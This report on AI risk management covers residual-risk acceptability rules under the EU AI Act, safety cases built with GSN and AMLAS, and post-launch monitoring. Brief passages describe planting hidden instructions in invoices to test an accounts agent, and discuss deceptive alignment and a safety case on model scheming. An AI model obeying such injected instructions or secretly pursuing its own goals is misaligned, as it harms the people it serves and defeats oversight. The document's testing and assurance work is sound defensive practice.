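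Catalogues of treatments seldom help with this question. Saeri and colleagues define a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". By that definition, an action that doesn't work isn't a mitigation, but the researchers relied on each document's description and acknowledge that they didn't evaluate effectiveness, cost or interactions. Only seven of the 13 documents they reviewed explicitly link their mitigations to particular risks. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, notes that the MIT taxonomy also doesn't record how mature each mitigation is. A company therefore can't tell from the taxonomy whether an entry is an established practice or an untested idea.

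Researchers have measured the effects of some treatments, but the results can be hard to compare. For example, retrieval, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers, is one way to reduce fabricated answers. Popchanovska and colleagues cite a study in which general-purpose models gave false information in 58% to 88% of their answers to questions about US federal court cases. In another study, legal research tools from two major publishers, which use retrieval, gave false information in more than 17% of queries. Retrieval probably accounts for some of the difference, but the studies asked different questions and tested different models, which are now out of date. Even a large improvement may not be enough, since a lawyer can't rely on a tool that is wrong in one in six queries.

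For the largest risks, most of the evidence on how well treatments would work is expert judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 experts surveyed expected pragmatic mitigations to make harm less severe. Even with those mitigations, they put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% in five areas: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

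An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that skilled attackers can get around current safeguards, that a safeguard's effect varies with the setting, and that developers often apply safeguards inconsistently. It attributes much of the uncertainty to a lack of shared metrics. Because effects vary with the setting, it is risky to rely on a figure measured on someone else's system. A monitor that catches 95% of one agent's errors may catch far fewer of another's, and a reviewer who is careful with 20 cases a day may not be as careful with 500.

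A team can get better evidence by testing its own system with and without the treatment. For the accounts agent, it could prepare 200 invoices with hidden instructions. If the agent obeys 30 without a new filter and six with it, the filter has cut successful attacks by 80% in this test. The team also needs to run genuine invoices through the filter to see how many it blocks by mistake. Then it should let testers who know how the filter works try to get past it, because real attackers will adapt. To measure human review, the team can plant errors among ordinary payments without telling the reviewers when, and count how many they catch at the start and end of a long shift.

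## When is the remaining risk acceptable?

If a filter cuts the number of hidden instructions an accounts agent obeys from 30 in 200 to six in 200, the company still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Engineers and lawyers have several rules for such decisions, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same safeguard. European law doesn't clearly specify which rule to use.

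### Six rules and one safeguard

A hypothetical grid company wants to replace its old fault detection equipment with an AI system. The new detector would cause fewer needless power cuts, a benefit worth €2 million over ten years. It would also miss some faults, which can start fires. The chance of such a fire is about 1 in 200 a year, or 5% over the ten years, and a fire would do €5 million of harm, including injuries. A second sensor would cost €200,000 and halve the chance of a fire, preventing an expected €125,000 of harm (2.5% of €5 million).

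A **fixed numerical limit** doesn't depend on the cost of reducing the risk. If the limit is one fire in 300 years, the company needs the sensor. If it is one in 100 years, the detector passes without the sensor, and if it is one in 1,000 years, the company can't use the detector even with the sensor. Such a limit is easy to check, but once a system passes, the limit gives the company no reason to improve it, even if the improvement would cost almost nothing.

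Another rule is that the new system must be **no worse than the system or person it replaces**. If the old equipment led to a fire once in 250 years, the detector meets this rule only with the sensor. The result depends on what the new system is compared with. An automated car might be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a sober, experienced one.

**Plain cost-benefit analysis** rejects the sensor, because €200,000 is more than €125,000.

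Under the rule that risk must be **as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)**, the company has to pay for a safeguard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. The test comes from English law, where the leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). As a formula, the company must add the safeguard if

cost ≤ d × value of the harm prevented,

where d is the disproportion factor. With a factor of 3, the company has to spend up to €375,000, so it must buy the sensor. With a factor of 1.5, the ceiling is €187,500 and it need not. A factor of 1 turns ALARP into plain cost-benefit analysis. There is no single agreed factor, and some risk managers raise it as the risk grows.

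ALARP usually applies only to a middle band of risks. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes a band above it, where risks are intolerable and nobody may take them, and a band below it, where risks are too small to justify further effort.

Read strictly, **"as far as possible"** requires the company to buy the sensor at any price, even €20 million.

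Finally, the company can **weigh risk against benefit**. Unlike cost-benefit analysis, which is used here to evaluate a safeguard, this rule applies to the whole system. Without the sensor, the expected harm from fires is 5% of €5 million, or €250,000. The benefit is €2 million, so the detector is acceptable as it is.

| Rule | What decides | Must the company buy the sensor? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of one fire in 300 years | Chance of a fire | Yes |
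| No worse than the old equipment | One fire in 250 years | Yes |
| Plain cost-benefit | €200,000 against €125,000 | No |
| ALARP with a factor of 3 | €200,000 against €375,000 | Yes |
| As far as possible | Whether the sensor works | Yes, at any price |
| Risk against benefit | €250,000 against €2 million | No |

A law can also combine these rules. EU law on medical devices requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the ratio of benefit to risk. If that law covered the grid, the company would have to buy the sensor, unless the sensor caused so many false alarms that customers lost much of the benefit.

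### Each hazard and the total

Under the current text of Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must choose measures that make both "the relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk acceptable.

The overall test is needed because small risks add up. Suppose a system has 24 hazards (not the 24 root causes listed earlier), each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious injury in a year. The provider accepts a risk of up to 1 in 50,000 for a single hazard and 1 in 10,000 for the system. Each hazard's risk is half the limit, but together they come to 24 in 100,000, or about 1 in 4,000, which is above the limit for the system.

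Without the overall test, a provider could also pass by dividing one hazard into several entries. If "the car does not brake for a pedestrian" has a risk of 1 in 20,000, the provider could replace it with four entries, for day, night, rain and snow, each with a risk of 1 in 80,000. All four would pass, although the car would be no safer. Dividing entries does not help a provider pass the overall test, because the total risk stays the same.

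The test for each hazard catches problems that the overall test misses. A system whose only hazard has a risk of 1 in 20,000 passes the overall test but fails the test for that hazard. The harm may fall entirely on one group, such as children, and a good result elsewhere shouldn't make up for it.

Adding the risks gives the highest possible chance that at least one of the injuries happens. If one power failure sets off all 24 hazards, the chance is only 1 in 100,000, but all 24 occur together. The provider also has to say what the figure refers to, because if the risk is 1 in 4,000 a year for each unit and the provider sells 10,000 units, it should expect two or three serious injuries a year.

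Some harms, such as a burn and a discriminatory rejection, cannot be added together, so for many systems the overall judgement has to rest partly on argument.

The Act doesn't define "acceptable". Schuett suggests borrowing the definition in Guide 51, which refers to the current values of society, and reading it in light of the Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Schuett also infers that a provider that can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level must stop developing and deploying the system. Article 9 doesn't state this, but the test is hard to read any other way.

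### The case for reasonableness

The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that this rule was unworkable because a provider can always add another safeguard and so would never know when to stop.

Their main evidence comes from medical devices. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for devices, once treated "as far as possible" as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The European Commission objected in 2010, and the European edition of 2012 required manufacturers to reduce all risks as far as possible, regardless of economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when a manufacturer could stop reducing risks. Some consultants told clients to keep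 weighing costs, but in a separate document.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that, in practice, certifiers accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a manufacturer has done everything possible, and they expected the same for AI. But "state of the art" seems to mean little more than good industry practice, so the largest companies would help decide how much risk the public bears. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it would accept, because it feared losing ground to OpenAI.

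They preferred reasonableness, as courts apply it in negligence cases. Courts consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 km/h would save lives, but it would make cars almost useless. A surgeon's electric scalpel is safer at lower power, but with too little power it can't cut. A safeguard that makes an AI system worse at catching medical errors can lead to deaths.

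Reasonableness can also make the rule stricter. Even after a provider has done everything possible to reduce the risk, a system may be too dangerous for the little good it does. A rule based only on the provider's efforts would still allow that system.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino discuss several good objections. "As far as possible" is a clear signal to careless companies. Weighing costs requires judging the value of an activity and of the people it affects. Even judges find this difficult, and engineers would have to do it before anyone has used the system. Providers also save money whenever they resolve a doubt in their own favour.

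They reply that a strict rule still requires these judgements, because someone has to decide when to stop, and only hides the reasons for them. To protect the public, they would give safety more weight than cost and err on the side of caution when uncertain. They suggest ALARP as a compromise, and they want regulators and affected people to help decide.

The argument that every rule needs a stopping point is convincing. The evidence that strict rules encourage concealment is weaker because it comes mainly from a paper by the certifiers and advice on consultants' websites. None of it shows that devices became more dangerous after 2012 or that manufacturers added fewer safeguards.

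Providers can manipulate a reasonable rule too. In the grid case, ALARP with a factor of 3 requires the sensor because the company values a fire at €5 million. If it used €2.5 million, the harm prevented would fall to €62,500 and the most it would have to spend to €187,500. It could then leave out the sensor and use the calculation to justify the decision. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call such manipulation "risk hacking". They are mainly concerned that providers will choose a method that keeps their system out of the high-risk category, but providers face the same temptation when they judge their residual risk. Under ALARP, someone other than the provider therefore needs to set, or at least check, the value of the harm and the disproportion factor.

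### What the final text kept

The final Act includes some wording from the Parliament's amendments but omits the parts that most clearly called for weighing costs and benefits.

| | Commission's draft, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| Reduction through design | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
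| Residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Weighing against the system's benefits | No | Yes | No |
| Role for outside experts and stakeholders | No | Where relevant | No |

Article 9(3) covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce. The Council, which represents the member states, added this limit. The final text also calls for "appropriate and targeted" measures and an "appropriate balance" in carrying them out.

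So reasonableness still appears in several places, but not in the acceptability test itself. Teichmann nevertheless reads Article 9(5) as a form of ALARP, in which providers reduce a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. Article 9's wording about balance supports that reading, but the article mentions neither cost nor gross disproportion. Ebers (2024) criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis, which suggests that a system's benefits can't easily justify its risks.

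Both readings probably require the €200,000 sensor, because it is technically feasible and its cost isn't grossly disproportionate if the factor is 3. At €400,000, the company could leave the sensor out under ALARP, but not under a literal reading of "technically feasible". Even under the literal reading, the company could argue that the sensor is a separate control and isn't appropriate at that price. The words "technically feasible" apply to design and development, while the Act requires separate controls only "where appropriate".

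A provider therefore can't safely rely on ALARP alone. A prudent provider would record which measures were feasible, why it rejected any of them, and why the remaining risk is acceptable anyway.

### Criteria without levels

In the draft standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC specify no acceptable levels of risk and leave providers to set the criteria. The draft has one process for setting criteria for individual residual risks and another for the overall residual risk, in line with the two tests in Article 9(5).

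Leaving out the levels makes sense because the standard has to cover recruitment tools, grid equipment and medical software, and one number could hardly suit them all. But two providers could follow the same process for similar products and accept very different risks. Under the draft, providers are also to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when they decide whether a system is suitable for the market, and the draft defines this as what people currently accept as good practice. So Fraser and Bello y Villarino's worry about industry setting the level also applies to the draft.

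Fundamental rights have their own annex, which covers differences in how far the law protects each right and how to set criteria for interference with them. The separate treatment makes sense because there is no agreed unit for a loss of privacy, whereas an engineer can estimate how many fires a detector will fail to prevent. Some legal scholars also consider it contradictory to measure the value of a fundamental right.

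The law can also rule out a trade-off that a calculation would allow. Suppose it would cost €200,000 to stop a recruitment tool from rejecting qualified women, and the provider values their lost opportunities at €50,000. Even ALARP with a factor of 3 would let the provider leave the tool unchanged. Teichmann notes that the Act gives no numerical limit for bias, but expects systematic discrimination to count as an unacceptable residual risk because it conflicts with the right to equal treatment. Compensating the women or citing the tool's benefits wouldn't make the risk acceptable.

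Rights can still be balanced against other interests, and Gasiola and colleagues argue that the whole Act is based on such balancing. For example, the Act bans employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety purposes. Unlike lawmakers, who did that balancing in public, a provider that sets its own criteria usually does it in private.

### Can a low probability excuse a catastrophe?

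Most of the rules so far combine probability and severity, so a very bad outcome can be acceptable if it is unlikely enough. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) rejects that idea for robots that keep learning after people start using them. It starts from the premise that nobody can fully align such a robot with human values, because people disagree about which values to choose and who may choose them, the values change, and engineers can't express all of them in a machine. Some incidents will therefore happen, and the question is which ones society can accept.

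They set three conditions. The residual risk must be limited, with credible bounds on the harm the robot can do. It must be justified, including to the people who bear it. The judgement must also stay open to change as new evidence arrives. On the first condition they write, "A low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable". A frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair.

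They give no further argument for that sentence, and taken literally it forbids too much. Death is irreversible, so no probability of a fatal accident would be low enough for a car, an aircraft or a lift. The sentence would also forbid their own example of acceptable risk, a well-designed playground, because a child can die from a short fall.

The literal rule also fails when every option could cause irreversible harm. The Dutch program for detecting sepsis in premature babies will sometimes miss an infection, and a baby may die. If doctors miss more infections without the program, more babies could die if the hospital refuses to use it. A ban on irreversible harm would rule out both options, but comparing the program with current care can help the hospital choose.

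A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend: a low probability isn't enough by itself. One reason is that estimates of rare events are often wrong. Say a team calculates a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance that it has overlooked something and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the team's estimate. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong, and refining the original calculation won't reduce it. A physical limit on what the robot can do might.

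A 1 in a million chance of killing a million people has the same expected number of deaths as the certain death of one person. It is still reasonable to spend more on preventing the first, because a society can recover from a small accident, learn from it and compensate the victims, but may not be able to after a catastrophe. ALARP can allow for this with a higher disproportion factor for the gravest risks, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider it well suited to AI for that reason.

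The useful part of van Lier and colleagues' argument is the demand for credible bounds. For a household robot, these could include weak motors, a low top speed and a switch that cuts the power. They plan to introduce robots in stages, first in organisations such as museums and hospitals and only later in homes, with the option of stopping at each stage. This staged approach works if early failures are small enough to learn from, but it offers less protection against a failure that could be catastrophic the first time. They leave systems based on language models to future work.

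### Tiers for the largest models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to deal with harms of that kind, such as attacks with biological weapons. Article 9 doesn't apply to the models themselves, but the EU's Code of Practice contains a similar pair of tests. Before going ahead, a developer that signs the code has to determine that each "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models) is acceptable, and that the overall systemic risk is too.

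The Code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer also explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict the model, or keep it off the market. Like the draft standard, the Code lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

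Companies' own frameworks are similar. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development. Anthropic has a lower threshold for models that could help people make known types of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons.

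These thresholds determine when a company must act, but they don't show how much risk remains after it has acted. If a model would raise the yearly chance of a deadly attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and safeguards stop 90% of the increase, the model still adds 1 in 10,000 a year. A framework based on capabilities can require the safeguards, but it doesn't determine whether the added 1 in 10,000 is acceptable. Companies have a reason to avoid such figures, since nobody can yet estimate them well. But without at least a rough range, an outsider can't tell how much risk a company has accepted.

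Some companies also judge their risk against that of their competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and finds that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is a version of "no worse than what it replaces", and unlike a fixed limit, it can let small increases accumulate. If each new model adds 10% to the risk from the models already available, each increase may look minor, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high.

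### Who should decide?

In the grid case, the customers get fewer power cuts, the company pays for the sensor, and the people who live near the line could lose their homes. Each group might choose a different rule.

The provider has to make the first judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it knows the system best and nobody else can judge this during development. But it also benefits from being lenient. Standards bodies are more detached, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that their members come mostly from industry and have little experience with human rights. Civil society groups often lack the money, the status or even the right to take part.

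Regulators have a better claim than a system's maker to decide what risks society should tolerate. The European Commission called this decision an "eminently political responsibility" in 2000. But regulators can't assess every system in detail, and they may know much less about a system than its maker does.

The people exposed to a risk know things that the other two may not notice, such as who can't leave quickly if a fire starts. Their agreement also matters for its own sake. People may put up with a danger because they know too little about it or have no alternative, so Van Lier and colleagues distinguish between a risk that people accept and one that is ethically acceptable, and look at who bears a risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation. But if every exposed person had a veto, almost no power line could be built, even one that made the whole area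 safer.

A regulator and the provider can share the decision. After consulting the people at risk, the regulator could set an upper limit on risk, the value assigned to serious harms, and the disproportion factor. The provider would then estimate its system's risk and apply those figures. In the grid case, the company could not halve the value assigned to a fire to avoid buying a sensor, but it could still look for a cheaper safeguard that works as well.

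The Parliament's draft would have involved experts and outside stakeholders in reducing risks where relevant. The final Article 9 leaves more to the provider, which doesn't have to consult the people living near the line.

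## How is the claim of acceptable risk argued and kept up to date?

A provider that judges its remaining risk acceptable still has to convince other people, such as its directors, its customers or an inspector. Test results aren't enough, because a score of 0.93 doesn't show how many people will get hurt. A safety case explains how the results relate to harm. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the car industry and health care now use them too.

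A safety case contains a claim that can be true or false, evidence such as test reports and operating logs, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The argument also rests on assumptions.

### A safety case for one hazard

Suppose the hypothetical grid company has bought the second sensor for its fault detector and now has to show that missed faults won't start fires too often. With invented figures, its safety case for this hazard could read:

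- **Claim:** On the lines in this region, missed faults start at most one fire in 300 years.
- **Argument:** A fault can start a fire if both the detector and the sensor miss it. The lines have 10 faults a year. The detector misses at most 5% of them, the sensor misses half of those, and one in 100 of the remaining faults starts a fire. That makes 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025 fires a year, or one in 400 years.
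- **Evidence:** Repair records show how many faults occur and how many start fires. In a test with 300 simulated faults, the detector missed eight, which puts its miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. The sensor caught five of those eight.
- **Assumptions:** Operators cut the power in time when they get an alarm, and the vegetation stays about as dry as it was when the company collected the records.

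Writing the case out shows that its weakest part is the evidence for the sensor. The sensor caught more than half of the faults the detector missed, but there were only eight of these, too few to rely on. The result is consistent with a sensor that catches only 29% of them, which would mean a fire about once in 280 years and exceed the limit. The company could simulate more faults until the detector has missed 60. If the sensor catches 38 of those, the company can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least half.

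Real safety cases can be long, so engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. They commonly use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club defines in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Claims, which GSN calls goals, go in rectangles. Arrows lead from the main goal to a strategy, which explains how the argument divides that goal, then to smaller goals and finally to circles that refer to the evidence. Other shapes hold the context, assumptions and justifications. In the grid company's diagram, "the sensor catches at least half of the faults that the detector misses" would have its own rectangle, and a reviewer could see at once that only eight faults supported it.

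### AMLAS

The best-known guidance on safety cases for machine learning is AMLAS, from the University of York. The current edition of *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* appears to be Version 1, from February 2021. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, describe the method in a journal article, using an object detector for self-driving cars as the example. AMLAS has six stages, which would apply to the grid detector as follows:

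1. **Scoping.** The team works out what the model has to contribute to the safety of the whole system. Here, it has to help keep fires below one in 300 years.
2. **Requirements.** The team turns this into requirements for the model, such as missing at most 5% of faults, including when the measurements are noisy.
3. **Data.** The team shows that its recordings are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
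4. **Learning.** It records how it trained the model and why it chose that type.
5. **Verification.** It tests the model on data that the developers haven't used.
6. **Deployment.** It tests the model inside the real system and plans for inputs that the model can't handle.

Each stage of Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) produces evidence and part of the argument. AMLAS supplies a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) pattern for each part of the argument. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's AMLAS web page links to published examples, including a pedestrian emergency brake and a satellite that detects wildfires.

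AMLAS covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error.

### From absent hazards to safety

The grid company's argument starts from a harm and works down to the model, whereas Schnitzer and colleagues (2024) start from the root causes. In their method, the driverless train's track detector has to meet a set of requirements for each AI hazard, and meeting them counts as evidence that the hazard is absent. Showing that each listed AI hazard is absent or controlled does not necessarily show that the system is acceptably safe.

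Schnitzer and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They describe their method as one of several parts of a safety case and say that it can't guarantee safety. But someone looking at a table of passed requirements may draw the conclusion anyway, and it depends on three further premises.

**The list of hazards is complete.** Teams can check this claim by comparing separately made lists and by using methods such as STPA, which can reveal hazards that no list contains. Test failures also provide some evidence. Suppose testers sort 200 failures of the track detector by cause and find six causes that occurred only once. By the Good-Turing rule, the chance that the next failure has a new cause is about 6 in 200, or 3%. This estimate holds only under the test conditions.

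**The tests represent real use.** A team can run the system in the background, as the Dutch hospital did with its sepsis program, and compare the inputs it receives with the test set. If a tenth of the train's journeys are in snow but only one test image in 100 shows snow, the team needs to add snowy images or give the existing ones more weight. A few months of background running may still miss rare conditions.

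**The claim that the hazards don't combine** needs evidence, because the track detector could pass separate tests in fog and with a dirty lens but fail when both occur together. Tests that combine conditions and tests of the whole train can provide this evidence. Srivastava recommends assuming that two safeguards may fail together until a test with both weakened shows otherwise. York also has guidance on whole systems, called SACE, which covers interactions between the actors in a system's surroundings. Lloyd's Register Foundation describes it as sitting above AMLAS.

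A team can't be certain of any of the three premises. If it is 90% confident in each, its confidence that all three are true is 73% if they are independent, and could be from 70% to 90% if they aren't. Even if all three are true, the conclusion doesn't cover harm from other causes, such as a broken camera, misuse, or a passenger who falls when the train correctly brakes.

The results are more useful as one branch of a larger safety case. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, AMLAS is generic and doesn't assume particular weaknesses in AI. A team could use AMLAS for the overall argument and use the list of AI hazards to check whether each stage covers the known problems.

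### Safety cases for newer AI systems

Two papers from 2026 disagree about how much of the traditional method suits the newest AI systems. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that that method isn't enough by itself, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. An application's owner may also depend on another company's model, which can change without notice.

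A review of 112 studies, most of them about AI, found that safety cases often claimed a system was "no worse" than another without defining how safe the other was. At most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and decisions after launch. The review then classified the types of claim, argument and evidence, and combined them into four reusable patterns, which cover abilities discovered during testing, systems that have no correct answer to test against, frequent updates, and numerical thresholds.

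Their worked example is a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score each bid for a contract. No bid has a definitively correct score, so the claim in the safety case is that a person and the model together are at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between reviewers was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person and the model, and the researchers concluded that the new process was no worse.

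That evidence is too weak for the claim. Two reviewers can agree and both be unfair to the same bidder, so consistency doesn't show that the process is fair or safe. The acceptance limit is also confusing. The paper gives the difference between the two processes as −0.2 percentage points in one place and 2.8% in another, and compares it with a limit of 5%. Inconsistency could rise from 3% to 8% if the limit applies to the difference, or from 3% to 5% if it applies to the new process alone, so neither reading supports a claim of "no worse".

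Feakins and colleagues think that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have neglected traditional methods. They compared an illustrative selection of 13 papers and company documents with practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. Much of the work on frontier AI focuses on the decision to release a finished model and bases the claim that the model is safe on tests that found nothing dangerous. They contrast this with aerospace, where aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

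Feakins and colleagues also found a safety case template with no argument connecting its evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. They object to another paper's suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems, since a company with a more dangerous model arguably needs a better safety culture.

They sketch an alternative in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), whose main claim is that a frontier model does not lead to catastrophe. It addresses two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. For each, the argument covers development, deployment and the period after release. For weapons, this could include filtering dangerous information out of the training data as well as testing whether the finished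 model refuses to help.

The sketch isn't a finished safety case, because its evidence comes from published research on various systems and some parts are undeveloped. It also has the completeness problem. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only two of many dangers, and controlling those two doesn't show that a model won't cause a catastrophe in some other way.

The two papers can be reconciled. If abilities appear only after training, developers have to test the finished model. But a test can miss an ability, so what the developers did to prevent it also matters. A safety case can include both kinds of evidence.

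### Arguing against the safety case

A developer that sets out to show that its system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. This is confirmation bias, and a release date makes it worse. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case rubber-stamps a decision. They cite the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, but it missed the key dangers. The review found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

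Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues cite, argues that AI companies should focus on collecting evidence about risk instead of arguing that their systems are safe. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a good safety case involves collecting such evidence throughout development. That is how the method is meant to work, but the Nimrod safety case shows that a company can produce the document without doing the work it requires.

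One safeguard is to record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. The 2021 edition of GSN has symbols for them. *Dialectic Extension*, the manual for a GSN drawing tool, describes how to attach a counter-goal to any part of the argument and mark that part as defeated if the challenge succeeds. For the grid company, a counter-goal might be "a storm can disable the detector and the sensor at the same time". It should stay in the diagram until someone has tested it, so that a later reader can see the answer. GSN also lets authors mark a step and explain how confident they are in it.

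Independent review is a stronger safeguard, because outsiders have less reason to want the system to pass. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's published safety case, which argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Two of them each checked one branch of the argument for defeaters, then criticised the other's work.

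The reviewers found that the safety case didn't define "severe harm" or specify which Google employees would use the model. The case also relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers gave two counterexamples that involved no stealth: a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

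The CrowdStrike example is better because the reviewers defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses or at least 100 deaths, and Knight Capital's loss doesn't qualify. Both events show that the premise is too broad. Since they were accidents, though, they aren't evidence that a model could deliberately cause such harm unnoticed.

The review shows that outsiders can find gaps in a published argument, but it doesn't show that finding them leads to better decisions. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to release the model. A better test would give several panels the same evidence about systems with known faults, give only half of the panels safety cases as well, and compare how many unsafe systems each group approves.

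### What reopens the argument

A safety case can become wrong without anyone changing the document. In the grid example, four kinds of event could do this:

- **Data drift.** New equipment on the grid changes the measurements, and the detector misses more faults. Drift can also affect an assumption. In a drought, one in 50 missed faults might start a fire instead of one in 100, which would double the risk to one fire in 200 years even if the detector worked as well as before.
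- **A model update.** The company retrains the detector, so the old test results describe a different model.
- **A new use.** The company installs the detector in another region, or lets it cut off the power by itself.
- **An incident.** A missed fault starts a fire, or nearly does.

The claim may also hold only for a limited time. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case noted that developers are working to improve some of the abilities that, according to the safety case, a model lacks. They recommend stating what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument.

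Repeating every test after every change would be expensive. Srivastava instead proposes that each piece of evidence have a review date and a list of the components it depends on. A major change to a component invalidates evidence that depends on it critically, calls for a new test if the dependence is weaker, and calls for a review if the dependence is only slight. After a small patch, even critical evidence needs only a review. If the grid company retrains its detector, the result could look like this:

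| Evidence | Dependence on the model | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's miss rate | Critical | Invalid |
| The sensor's success on faults that the detector missed | Critical | Invalid |
| How quickly operators respond to alarms | Relevant | New test |
| Repair records showing how many faults occur | None | Still valid |

The second row is easy to overlook because the sensor hasn't changed. But the new model may miss different faults, which the sensor may be worse at catching. Srivastava's categories are untested defaults, and they don't cover a series of small patches that together amount to a major change.

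### Monitoring after the launch

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after launch. A provider must have a monitoring plan and must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still complies with the Act. These data also feed into the risk management process in Article 9. A provider often needs the deployer's help. For example, a grid operator may learn of a missed fault long before the company that built the fault detector does.

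Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Waiting for a reportable incident before reviewing the safety case would be too late, because a missed fault that doesn't start a fire is also evidence against the safety case, even though it isn't a serious incident.

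Clause 12 of the draft European standard prEN 18228 covers activities before and after launch. A similar clause in ISO 14971, the medical device standard, requires manufacturers to check whether new information shows that a hazard was missed, that an individual risk or the overall risk is no longer acceptable, or that the state of the art has changed.

A provider still has to decide how much new information is enough to reopen the argument. The grid company can count the faults that the sensor finds after the detector has missed them. If the safety case is right, the detector misses at most one fault every two years and the sensor catches half of those, so the company should see one such fault about every four years. Suppose that drift raises the miss rate from 5% to 20%, which would mean a fire every 100 years. The company could reopen the case after one such fault in a year, or wait for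 two:

| Trigger | Chance of reopening in a year if the miss rate is still 5% | Chance if it has risen to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One fault | 22% | 63% |
| Two faults | 3% | 26% |

Waiting for two faults avoids most needless reviews, but the company would probably take years to notice the problem. A review costs far less than a fire, so one fault is the better trigger. The rule could be:

*If the sensor finds a fault that the detector missed, the risk manager has the detector tested within a month on 1,000 simulated faults based on recent measurements. If it misses more than 38, the company puts the old equipment back into service until engineers have fixed the detector.*

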